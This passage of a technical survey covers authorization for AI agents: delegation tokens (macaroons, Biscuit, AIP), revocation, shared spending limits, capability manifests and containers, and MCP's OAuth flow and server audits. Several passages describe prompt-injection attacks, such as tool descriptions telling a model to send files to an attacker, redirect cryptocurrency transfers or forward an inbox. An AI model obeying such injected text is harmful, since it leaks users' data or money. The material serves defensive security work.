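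The reviewing agent can't restore the permission. If it deletes the condition, it has to present s₀, which it never received and can't calculate from s₁. If it adds a line that allows sending, the service treats that line as another condition and still enforces the earlier one. The agent can only narrow the token further, for example by limiting its own helper to reading.

Anyone who checks a macaroon needs the secret key K, which also lets them create new tokens. This is harmless while the drafts service both issues and checks the tokens, but an outside company that had to check them could also forge them. Biscuit, a later format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block, and each holder can append a signed block of restrictions. A verifier needs only the issuer's public key, which can't be used to forge tokens. Biscuit restrictions are written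 in Datalog, a logic language, so they can express more complex conditions than macaroon restrictions can.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) compared these standards in *Delegation Without Trust*. On their reading, token exchange records who delegated to whom but only partly supports narrowing authority, while macaroons and Biscuit do both. In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South sees a trade-off between the approaches. A central server makes policy and revocation easier to manage, but every handover has to wait for it. Offline narrowing avoids the wait, but no established mechanism carries a revocation down a chain of tokens that agents have already passed on.

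Removing the reviewing agent's permission to send also doesn't guarantee that the draft stays inside the company. That agent may have another tool that can transmit text. Its comments also go back into the assistant's prompt, and the assistant can still send. If the draft contains an injected instruction, the reviewing agent may repeat it in a comment, and the assistant may carry it out.

A service can enforce only the restrictions it receives. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The policy records this correctly, but the system turns it into a credential that permits sending mail without limiting the content or recipient. The mail service then validates the credential and may deliver any message to anyone.

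### Recording and withdrawing a chain

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) uses Biscuit tokens to narrow an agent's authority and record the whole delegation chain. In its worked example, a person's system signs an opening block that lets an orchestrating agent search, send email, spend up to 500 cents, and delegate up to three times within 30 minutes. The orchestrator appends a block for a research agent that allows only searching, with a 100-cent limit. This block must also state a purpose, here a query about trends in climate policy. The search server verifies every signature and restriction before it answers. At the end, the research agent can append a block that reports the result and the cost.

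Token exchange can record the original chain in nested actor claims, although a server may omit them. Prakash overlooks these claims in arguing that token exchange leaves no record of the chain. AIP's advantage is that every step has its own signature and limits, which the final service can check itself. However, an attacker who captures AIP's "invocation-bound capability token" can still replay it until it expires, so the name overstates what the design provides. The closing report is also the agent's own account unless someone else confirms it.

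In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attacks, 100 of each of six kinds. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the kinds but missed excessive delegation and blank statements of purpose, which it has no rules against. With a live language model, AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds to a task of 2.7 seconds. These tests ran on one machine, without the delays and faults of a real network.

AIP relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour and has little provision for revocation. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) covers what should happen when someone withdraws a single delegation. Suppose the report assistant and a contracts assistant have both authorized the same reviewing agent, which has authorized a style checker in another company. If the report assistant withdraws its delegation, a system that revokes everything below that link would shut down both the reviewing agent and the style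 checker, although the contracts assistant still needs them. If only the report assistant had authorized the reviewing agent, both should lose access, but a system that can revoke only within its own company would miss the style checker.

Liu and colleagues treat delegations as arrows in a graph G that starts from trusted roots. If reach(G) is the set of agents that some unbroken path connects to a root, then withdrawing a delegation e should cut off exactly these agents:

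T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

An agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn delegation. The calculation has to consider simultaneous withdrawals together. If both assistants withdraw at once and the calculation considers each withdrawal separately, the reviewing agent would keep running, because the other path would seem to remain each time.

The problem is common enough to matter. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. In all 320 cases where a shared agent still had another source of authority, VERA let the agent continue, while revoking the whole branch would have stopped it.

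The rule assumes that any one authorization is sufficient, so it doesn't fit a task that needs two approvals. It also has to apply to each permission separately. For example, the contracts assistant's delegation justifies keeping the reviewing agent running, but not letting it keep reading Dana's draft. VERA also doesn't notify services when authority is withdrawn, and a service that hasn't yet learned of the withdrawal will continue to accept the old authority.

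### A limit that several agents share

Attenuation ensures that no agent receives more authority than the agent that delegated to it, but that isn't enough when a limit applies to the task as a whole. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one, so the user gets two items even though both agents obey their limits.

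Every check succeeds. Narrowing guarantees that each agent's allowance is at most the user's limit, but the user needs the sum of the allowances to stay within that limit. In the example, each allowance is one, which is permitted, but the sum is two.

Prakash acknowledges the same gap in AIP. Each token's budget limits only that token, and the verifier doesn't track spending. An orchestrator with 500 cents could give six research agents 100 cents each, and together they could spend 600. Prakash leaves it to the software that runs the agents to limit the total. That software can't divide a single item among agents. It could divide a sum of money in advance, but an agent that needed more might then stop while another had money left.

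Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record of how much of the limit remains. Each agent must reserve what it needs before buying, and the system must check the remaining amount and make the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents could see that one item is left and each buy one, exceeding the limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that makes such a reservation against both the per-transaction limit and the total limit before issuing a single-use credential.

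The shared record makes macaroons and Biscuit somewhat less convenient. An agent can still narrow a token offline, but it must contact the service that keeps the count before spending from a shared limit. If that service is down, purchases must either wait or go ahead without the limit being enforced.

Retries make the count harder to keep. Suppose a purchasing agent sends an order and the connection times out. The shop may or may not have received the order, so sending it again could buy a second item. The usual remedy is to give the operation an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so that the shop can recognize a repeat and ignore it. This works well for conventional software, which repeats the same request. But an agent may respond to the timeout with a new plan, such as changing the order, splitting it in two or trying another shop, and Zhou and Zhang point out that the new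 attempt may then not carry the original identifier.

It's also unclear after a timeout whether to keep the reservation. If the system releases it, another agent may buy a second item. If the system holds it indefinitely, a failed order can block the task. Revoking the agent's permission would prevent a retry, but it wouldn't cancel an order the shop had already accepted. Zhou and Zhang would keep the item reserved and mark the outcome as unknown until the shop confirms what happened. Some services can't confirm an outcome, cancel a request or detect a duplicate, so recovery rules have to differ between services. A refund can make up for a second purchase, but if the assistant times out while sending Dana's report and then sends it by another route to the wrong person, the report can't be recalled.

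## Manifests that declare what a tool or agent may do

A token limits an agent only at services that check tokens, but many tools run on the user's own computer. Suppose the report assistant starts a local MCP server to read files. The server usually runs as an ordinary program under Dana's account, so it can open her private keys as easily as the approved records. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP defines messages and roles but leaves the application and its developers to limit what servers can do.

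A capability manifest is a machine-readable file that lists what a component may access. It limits access only if other software enforces it. Several kinds of file look like manifests, but no software enforces them.

### Descriptions, requests and limits

People or programs can use a description to learn what a tool or agent does, but the description doesn't restrict what it can do. One example is the Agent Card in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different makers work together. The card is a JSON file with an agent's name, address, skills and accepted sign-in methods, which other agents use to find the agent and decide whether to send it work. An agent whose card lists only translation can still send mail if it holds the credentials.

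MCP has had descriptions of this sort, called tool annotations, since March 2025. Four yes-or-no hints indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a server's author leaves them out, the defaults assume the riskier answer for each. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the protocol's blog, explains that clients must distrust the hints unless they trust the server, because an author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. A company can still use the hints, for example to skip the confirmation step for read-only tools on its own servers. To guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a program.

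The format for agent skills has a similar weakness. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Its author can fill in a field called `allowed-tools`, but according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the specification does not require the software running the skill to do anything with it. Some agents may ignore the field, so a user can't rely on it when deciding whether to install a skill.

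A permission request lists the access a component needs, and a person or policy can grant or refuse it. Android apps make such requests in their manifests. Only a limit, a rule that software outside the component enforces, restricts access. A request depends on a limit because a refusal has no effect if the component already has the access. For example, the operating system might show a file server one folder and no others.

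### The AgentBound manifest

AgentBound turns requests into limits for MCP servers. It is a research prototype and not part of MCP. Its developers presented it at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026.

To decide what a manifest should express, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of agents from 11 papers and matched each one to Android permissions. Retrieving web pages, for example, corresponds to Android's `INTERNET` permission. Because MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, they then compared this list with macOS's permission system. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, such as body sensors, and merged precise and approximate location. They added environment variables (settings that often contain API keys), control of other processes, and the clipboard. The final vocabulary has 18 capabilities covering files, the system, networks, peripherals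 such as cameras, and a few other resources.

A manifest contains a short description in English and a list of capabilities from this vocabulary. For a server that reads and writes files, it would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Reads and writes files in a local folder.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

These capabilities are still very general. For example, `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` doesn't specify which folder the agent may read. When the agent runs, somebody has to turn each capability into a specific permission, which is then enforced by a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and the network.

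| Capability in the manifest | Permission the user approves | How the container enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` | Reading one named folder | It contains a read-only view of that folder |
| `mcp.ac.filesystem.write` | Writing to a named file or folder | It contains a writable view of that file or folder |
| `mcp.ac.network.client` | Contacting a named web address | Its firewall lets through traffic to that address |
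| `mcp.ac.system.env.read` | Reading named environment variables | It contains only those variables |

Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that documents a program. On the first run, the user approves reading the source code folder, writing to the README file, and contacting one documentation website. AgentBound blocks any request outside the manifest, such as one for environment variables. A developer whose server only ever contacts one address can put that address in the manifest. Permissions that change from run to run, such as access to the working folder, need the user's consent each time.

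### Enforcement by container

The enforcing part of AgentBound, called AgentBox, runs each server in a container that starts with no access to the user's files or settings. Developers don't have to change their servers. AgentBox sets up the network in three steps:

1. The container downloads the server's package from a public registry while the network is still open.
2. It looks up the numeric addresses of the approved websites and adds a firewall rule for each.
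3. It blocks all other traffic.

Injected text can't change these rules, because the model has no control over them. Suppose an attacker alters a tool's description to instruct the model to overwrite every source file and send the contents to `malicious.org`. The model may try, but the file server has read-only access to the source folder, and the web server can contact only the documentation site.

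The design has some gaps. Code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access, so a malicious package could act before the firewall rules apply. The rules also identify websites by IP address, and unrelated websites often share one, so allowing one site can allow others. Access to a camera or microphone is all or nothing. Anyone who can exploit a flaw in Docker, the container software, could bypass all the limits.

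### How well AgentBound worked

Few servers come with a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator that uses language models to write one from a server's code and documentation. They ran it on 296 of the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in a public directory. According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables and 74.1% read files.

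The researchers then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' maintainers and asked whether they were correct and complete. Only 25 maintainers replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest unchanged, four rejected it as inaccurate, and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline figure of 80.9% correct without changes is therefore based on 17 of 21 verdicts. The other 71 maintainers might have answered differently, which the paper lists as a possible source of bias.

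No maintainer reported a missing capability, but two of the researchers found some when they wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%), and 23 of the 29 mismatches were capabilities the generator had left out. An omission is probably less dangerous than a surplus permission, because the container blocks something the server needs and somebody soon notices. A surplus permission causes no visible fault and can stay in the manifest for years.

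AgentBound's security tests began with a server written to steal a private key. The server succeeded without a container. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the key file blocked too, it could not read the key. The tests then used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight and failed to stop five. The remaining server combined several attacks, only some of which AgentBound could stop.

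In one of the successes, the firewall blocked the connection when a maps server secretly switched to an attacker's address. One of the failures involved a time server whose description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to an address it supplied. The agent made those transfers with a different tool, and the time server itself accessed nothing unusual, so the container blocked nothing. In all these tests, the researchers wrote or checked the manifests and approved the permissions themselves, so the results apply to accurate manifests and attentive users.

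The container slowed common operations by an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine. Starting a server took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, which hardly matters for a server that starts once per session.

### Manifests for agent skills

A skill's instructions go into the agent's prompt and can influence how the agent uses every tool, so a container around one server can't control the skill. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each skill a manifest and checks it whenever the agent calls a tool. Each entry lists a capability and a rule (allow, deny or ask the user), and can include conditions, such as staying within the current project folder.

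Before a tool runs, the agent passes the call to SkillGuard, which works out the capability it requires and looks for a matching entry. Shell commands are harder to check because one command can read files, install software and contact a website. A second language model therefore reads each shell command and any scripts it refers to, and lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks that list as well, and blocks the command if the analysis fails. Its enforcement is weaker than AgentBound's because it depends partly on a model interpreting the code correctly.

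In one test, an attacker added a plausible backup step to a skill for editing Word documents. The script was written to send the document to the attacker's server. The skill's manifest did not include posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills with three coding agents, all running smaller models. When the attacker disguised the malicious instruction as part of the normal work, SkillGuard reduced the share of successful attacks from 35.3% to 20.7%. Successful attacks fell from 12 to 3 out of 50 on OpenAI's Codex, but only from 39 to 27 on Google's Gemini CLI. The agents completed 80.6% of legitimate tasks with SkillGuard and 87.1% without it. Codex accounted for the whole difference, probably because some manifests left out permissions that it needed.

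The tests favored SkillGuard in one respect, because two researchers wrote the manifests from clean copies of the skills. The author of a malicious skill would also write its manifest, and could include permission to post to the web. The tests also put SkillGuard at a disadvantage by automatically approving every permission in the manifest, when a real user might have refused some.

### The same action in different tasks

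Even an accurate manifest can allow too much for the task at hand. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that analyses code repositories. If one user wants a report that includes details of the computer and is uploaded to a given address, the skill has to collect those details and upload the report. Both actions are excessive if another user wants only a local summary of recent risky changes. A single manifest for the skill has to permit both actions for the first user, so it also permits them for the second.

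Wu and colleagues define excess for an action a and a user's request p:

OverPriv(a, p) = Sensitive(a) ∧ (¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p))

A sensitive action, such as reading private data or running a command, is excessive if the request doesn't authorize it or if the agent could complete the task without it. SkillScope tests the second condition by running the skill twice on the same request, once as written and once without the action. A language model then judges whether the second run still does what the user wanted.

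In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 that took excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. Among 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, it found excessive actions in 6,590, or 9.6%. One skill, meant to chart a user's working hours, also contained instructions to send the report, network settings and command history to an outside Telegram account. In most of the 6,590 skills, the excess came at least partly from the written instructions, which a scan of the code alone would miss.

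SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an action applies only to tasks that call for it. This cut excessive actions in the test tasks from 472 to 54, and the agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When the researchers deleted the actions instead, it completed only 144. However, the new condition is a sentence in the skill's instructions, and the model decides whether it applies. Some of the remaining excessive actions occurred because the model overlooked the condition among the surrounding text. For software to enforce the condition, something would first have to work out which permissions the task needs.

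### Audits of MCP servers

To measure excess permissions, an auditor has to compare what a program may do with what it needs to do. Most MCP servers have no manifest, and a local server can usually do whatever its user can, so audits have mostly counted sensitive operations or missing protections instead.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 MCP servers for calls to sensitive functions. They found calls to network functions in 1,438 servers, to functions that control processes or the system in 1,237, and to file functions in 613. The counts show how much harm a compromised server could do, but not how many servers have more access than they should, since many presumably need that access to work.

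For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 publicly reachable servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth. Across a wider set of 640 servers, he counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without any access control. A manifest could limit what a stranger's commands can reach, but it would not fix the missing sign-in.

Automated scanners can flag risky servers before anyone installs them, with varying success. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The scanner flagged both Python servers by reading their code, but missed all seven JavaScript servers because it could not yet analyse that language. It flagged all nine when it ran them in a sandbox and monitored what they did. The set included no harmless servers, so the test does not measure how often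 the scanner raises false alarms.

Cloud computing offers a better measure of excess, because developers there have to write down each program's permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which run on a cloud provider's machines only when something calls them, and found that 47.7% had more permissions than they needed. The median application had nine and needed one. Much of the excess came from wildcards, which grant a whole group of permissions at once. If MCP developers adopt manifests, they may well use wildcards too.

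### Tools that change after approval

A provider can change a tool after a user has approved it. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for cases where a provider gains approval with a harmless tool and then makes it malicious. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool with permission to access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks after the user approves it, the provider changes its code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads what it finds. The tool's name and version number stay the same, so the user is not asked to approve it again.

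Their proposed extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), makes changes to a tool's definition visible:

1. The provider signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions.
2. The user's software checks the signature with the provider's public key.
3. If the user approves the tool, the software stores the version and a hash of the definition.
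4. If the version or the hash later changes, the software asks the user to approve the tool again.

The signature prevents an outsider from altering the definition or publishing a fake tool under the provider's name. It gives less protection against the provider, who holds the signing key. In the wallpaper example, the provider could change the code without changing the definition, and the signature and hash would still match. ETDI can also include a hash of the interface through which the tool communicates with its backend, but that hash also stays the same if only the code behind the interface changes. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible, but they did not measure how many attacks it stops.

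ClosureBound, described in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026), checks whether the code of a skill and everything it depends on is still the exact version that somebody approved. This is practical for code on the user's machine, but a user has no direct way to inspect code on a provider's server. If the wallpaper tool ran locally, a container could also protect the documents from the new code.

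### Lessons from Android

AgentBound, SkillGuard and ETDI all borrow from Android, which has required apps to have manifests since its first release in 2008. Android's early record suggests two problems that agent manifests are likely to share.

The first is that developers request too much. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin et al., 2011) examined 940 apps and found that about a third had permissions they did not need. Most of the developers seemed to be trying to request the right permissions, but poor documentation led some to add extra ones. A generator like AgentBound's could help because it works from the code instead of the developer's guess.

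The second is that users pay little attention. At the time, Android listed all of an app's permissions at installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. In another study, *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to this list. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. From 2015, Android asked about sensitive permissions one at a time, when an app first needed them.

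AgentBound's consent dialogs resemble this later approach, but an agent may use many servers and work in a different folder each time, so users could see frequent prompts. ETDI adds a prompt whenever a tool definition changes. Users who see many prompts may approve them out of habit, and according to the Model Context Protocol post, developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. An administrator could reduce the prompts by approving fixed folders and addresses in advance, but only if the agent's needs are predictable.

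### Manifests that are too broad, out of date or beside the point

A container enforces the permissions its manifest and user grant, even if they are far too broad. One maintainer who replied to Bühler and colleagues objected that permission to read environment variables should cover only the variables the server uses. AgentBound lets the user choose the variables at run time, but someone in a hurry could approve them all. Another maintainer found that the generator had included permission to read files in the manifest for a server that only contacted online services.

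Manifests also tend to grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how developers request more permissions as they add features but do not give any up when they remove features. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents and related systems, and found that the field was good at demonstrating attacks but weak on revoking capabilities and controlling agents after deployment. A company could run the generator again with each new version of a server and question any permission that no longer appears in its output.

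Tools with narrow manifests can still be dangerous in combination. The Model Context Protocol post cites the programmer Simon Willison, who warns of agents that can read private data, encounter untrusted content and send information out. One server might only read a calendar and another only run code, and both manifests could be accurate. In one such demonstration, researchers put instructions in a calendar event and used the two tools together to steal data. No single manifest shows this risk, because it depends on which tools the agent has in the same session.

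Finally, a manifest can't block harmful uses of a permission while allowing proper ones. In SkillGuard's tests, an agent received an injected instruction to forward every message in an inbox to an outside address. The attack succeeded because forwarding needs the same permissions as ordinary sending, which the manifest allowed. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting network permissions to particular domains. That would have stopped the backup script in the Word example, but probably not the forwarding, because the messages went out through the email service the skill was supposed to use. Stopping the forwarding would require checking each message's recipient before the call reached the service.

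## Controlling the connection between an agent and its tools

The natural place to check a message's recipient is the connection between the agent and its tools. On a governed tool connection, software outside the model authenticates, limits, checks and logs the agent's access. Surapani and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to ask which credential an agent is using. The system should also establish whose authority the agent is exercising, for what task, at which endpoint, within what constraints and with what evidence for an audit. For the report assistant's connection to the company's mail, the answers might be:

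| Question | Answer for the report assistant | What enforces or records it |
|---|---|---|
| Which server? | The company's mail server, `https://mail.example.com/mcp` | A list of approved servers, and a token that works only at this one |
| Which of its tools? | `search_email` and `send_email`, but not `delete_email` | A tool allowlist |
| With which arguments? | Sending only to `board@example.com` | A rule that checks each call |
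| Under whose authority? | Dana's | An access token that she approved |
| Recorded where? | In one log for all the company's agents | A gateway that every call passes through |

MCP's authorization specification deals mainly with the server and the authority. A company has to add most of the rest itself.

### How a client gets a token

The current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, is a finished release and the protocol's fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). On the official authorization page, Model Context Protocol assigns the familiar OAuth roles. The application that runs the agent contains an MCP client, which acts as the OAuth client, and the MCP server acts as the resource server. When the report assistant's application first connects to the mail server, the exchange goes like this:

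1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with status 401 and tells the client where to find a metadata document. It should also name the scope the client needs.
2. The client reads the document to find the authorization server, then fetches that server's own metadata.
3. The client obtains a client ID, unless it already has one.
4. The client opens Dana's browser at the authorization server, with a request that names the mail server and the scope.
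5. Dana signs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
7. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the mail server.

The first two steps remove the need to configure the client for each server in advance. But the MCP server also determines which authorization server the client uses, and a malicious MCP server can specify one that its operator controls. Several checks in the later steps guard against this.

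The code in step 5 passes through the browser, where an attacker might intercept it. A desktop application can't protect itself with a built-in secret, because every user has a copy of the application. MCP clients instead use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client generates a random verifier v and, in step 4, sends only its hash:

c = SHA-256(v)

In step 6 it sends v itself, and the authorization server checks that the hash of v equals c. An attacker who has only the code and c can't work out v, so the code is useless to them.

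An authorization server could also trick a client that uses several such servers into handing over a code that another server issued. Since July 2026, the client has had to record which issuer it expects and compare this with the issuer named in the response before sending the code anywhere. Authorization servers should include the issuer's name but don't yet have to. If the name is missing and the server hasn't advertised that it will include it, the client continues without the check.

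### Registering the client

The authorization server uses the client ID in step 3 to identify the application making the request and the return addresses that may receive its codes. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three ways to obtain a client ID. If someone has already registered the client by hand, it uses that registration. If the client and server have no prior relationship, which is the most common case, the client should use a Client ID Metadata Document, a method from an IETF draft. The client's ID is then a web address where the authorization server can look up its name and return addresses. The third method, dynamic registration, lets an unknown program register itself on the spot. MCP has deprecated this method but keeps it available for older authorization servers.

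*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why dynamic registration is risky when an authorization server accepts any return address. An attacker can register a client with a return address they control, then send a user a link that starts the sign-in. The sign-in page is genuine, but if the user approves, the server sends the authorization code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker wrote the request and already knows the verifier.

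A metadata document makes this attack harder, since the return addresses come from a website that the application's developer controls. It offers less protection to desktop applications, because many of them receive the code at an address on the user's machine, where another program could pose as the application.

### Tokens that work at only one server

In steps 4 and 6, the client must include a resource indicator, a parameter that contains the address of the MCP server where it will use the token. An existing OAuth standard, RFC 8707, defines this parameter. The authorization server can then issue a token whose audience is the mail server alone, and the mail server must reject any token not issued for it.

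Suppose Dana's client also connects to a malicious calendar server. The operator could present the token the calendar server receives to the mail server, but the mail server will refuse the token if it has an audience restriction.

An MCP server also must not pass a client's token on to another service. If the mail server relies on an outside mail provider, it needs a separate token for that provider and becomes an OAuth client itself. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers they examined closely. The arrangement can create a new confused deputy problem, because the server has its own authority at the provider and has to keep track of which user each request belongs to.

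The client must send the resource indicator even to authorization servers that don't support it. Such a server may issue a token without the right audience, which an MCP server that follows the rules will then reject. The protection therefore depends on the MCP server checking the audience, and the client can't directly observe that check.

### Asking for more scope

The assistant might start with a token that only lets it read mail. When it tries to send the report, the mail server should refuse and name the missing scope:

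```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="mail.send",
                         resource_metadata="https://mail.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client can then go through authorization again to get a token with more scope, which MCP calls step-up authorization. If S is the set of scopes it has already requested and C is the set named in the refusal, it should request:

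S ∪ C

The July revision specifies this union because a server may list only the scopes that the refused call needs, and a client that requested only those could lose the permissions it had before. The client should also limit its retries so that it doesn't keep requesting access it won't get.

Step-up authorization suits agents because nobody has to predict at the outset whether the assistant will need to send mail. But the set of scopes only grows, because the flow has no step for giving one back. After the assistant has sent its one report, it can keep sending mail for as long as its credentials last. The authorization request also includes the scope but not the call that prompted it, so Dana may not be able to tell whether the assistant is trying to send her report or following an injected instruction.

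A client can also get too much scope at the start. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope listed in the server's metadata. MCP's maintainers intend that list to cover only basic functions, but each server's developer decides what goes into it.

### Changes since the first version

MCP's authorization rules have changed in every revision:

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
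|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for servers reached over the web, and dynamic registration as the recommended way to get a client ID |
| 18 June 2025 | Metadata for finding the authorization server, resource indicators and the audience check |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred over dynamic registration |
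| 28 July 2026 | The issuer check, the union of scopes in step-up requests, client credentials tied to the authorization server that issued them, and dynamic registration deprecated |

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of the July changes is new to OAuth, and that they mostly clarify how established practice applies to agents. Many companies already run OAuth systems, which should make the changes easier to adopt. But existing servers still have to be updated, and one written to the March 2025 rules may well lack the audience check. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pace of change may help explain why servers follow the rules so unevenly.

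### What the specification leaves open

Authorization in MCP is optional, so a server that lets anyone call its tools still complies with the protocol. The rules above apply only when a developer decides to support authorization.

These rules don't apply to local servers, which an application starts as programs on the user's machine and exchanges messages with through standard input and output, the text channels that connect one program to another. Under the specification, these servers should take their credentials from the environment instead of using OAuth. The exception reflects MCP's origins. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, explains that its designers first had in mind a single application talking to a local server. The exception makes some sense because the application and the server already run under the same user's account, but it means that a local server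 needs a container or similar limit to restrict it.

Even when an MCP server uses OAuth, many of the services behind it accept only API keys. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes how users put these long-lived keys in configuration files, where an attacker can steal them. Authorization between the client and the MCP server does not protect those keys.

As in OAuth generally, each server decides what its scopes cover. The mail server might define `mail.send` to cover sending, replying and forwarding, to any recipient and with any attachment. If the assistant holds that scope, it is authorized to email an attacker as well as the board.

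### How MCP servers authenticate in practice

Ganesan cites two widely repeated figures, that 53% of MCP servers rely on static keys and that 8.5% use OAuth. Both come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which was published in October 2025 by Astrix, a company that sells credential management for agents. Astrix's researchers downloaded the README files of 5,205 code repositories and had a language model classify the credentials each file described. They did not test any running servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, and the model classified 26.4% of the servers as "unknown". API Evangelist's *Week of June 21* (2026) later attributed the 8.5% figure to Microsoft and applied it to deployed servers.

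The figures are also usually cited as evidence of whether servers require their own clients to sign in, but Skverer focused mostly on the credentials a server needs to reach the service behind it, such as a GitHub token.

In a study published in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected candidates from two search engines for internet-connected systems, sent each one the opening message of an MCP session, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Padilla's scans in July 2026 covered fewer servers but tested them more thoroughly. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) sampled servers from MCP's official registry and the hosting platform Smithery, both of which are public directories.

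| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skverer | README files from 5,205 repositories | 53% described static keys or tokens, 8.5% OAuth |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, 29.00% used static keys or tokens |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% did not use OAuth |
| Sohail | 76 reachable servers | 63 required authentication, 7 were open, 6 failed to connect properly |

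The results differ so much partly because the studies sampled different servers. Smithery puts a sign-in step in front of the servers it hosts, and 53 of the 56 that Sohail reached there required authentication, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. Of the servers Padilla found in one scan, 41.6% were gone three days later. Some of the servers he counted as lacking OAuth may have used API keys instead. Zhou and colleagues have the best estimate for public servers as a whole, but none of these studies covers servers inside company networks.

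An open server isn't always dangerous. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues looked at more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

OAuth also does not make a server safe if its developer implements it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The sample was not typical, because the researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration, and strict company access controls kept them from testing another 316. The result is still a good reason to retire dynamic registration.

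### Registries, allowlists and gateways

A company that lets its agents connect to any server they find depends on the care of every server's developer. It can instead keep a registry of reviewed servers and configure its agents to connect only to those. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't serve this purpose, since the MCP project presents it as an open catalogue for finding public servers, and a listing there isn't an endorsement. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that became stable in 2026, lets a company decide through its own sign-in system which servers its employees can use, and connects employees to those servers when they first log in.

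Requiring sign-in protects a server, but it also keeps a company from inspecting the server's tools until the company has an account there. Sohail's scanner checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions and found none, but it could examine only the seven open servers. The others did not list their tools without a sign-in.

For each approved server, a tool allowlist names the tools an agent may call. The report assistant's list could include `send_email` and leave out `delete_email`, even if one scope covers both. The list must be enforced outside the model. If the application only hides a tool from the model but would still execute a call to it, an injected instruction that names the tool might be enough to trigger that call.

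A gateway is a convenient place to enforce both lists. All the company's agents connect to it, and it logs permitted calls and forwards them to the servers behind it. Agentic Community's *OAuth Discovery Endpoints* describes an open-source gateway that refuses requests without a token. This gateway also publishes authorization metadata in the standard format, so clients can sign in to it much as they would to an MCP server.

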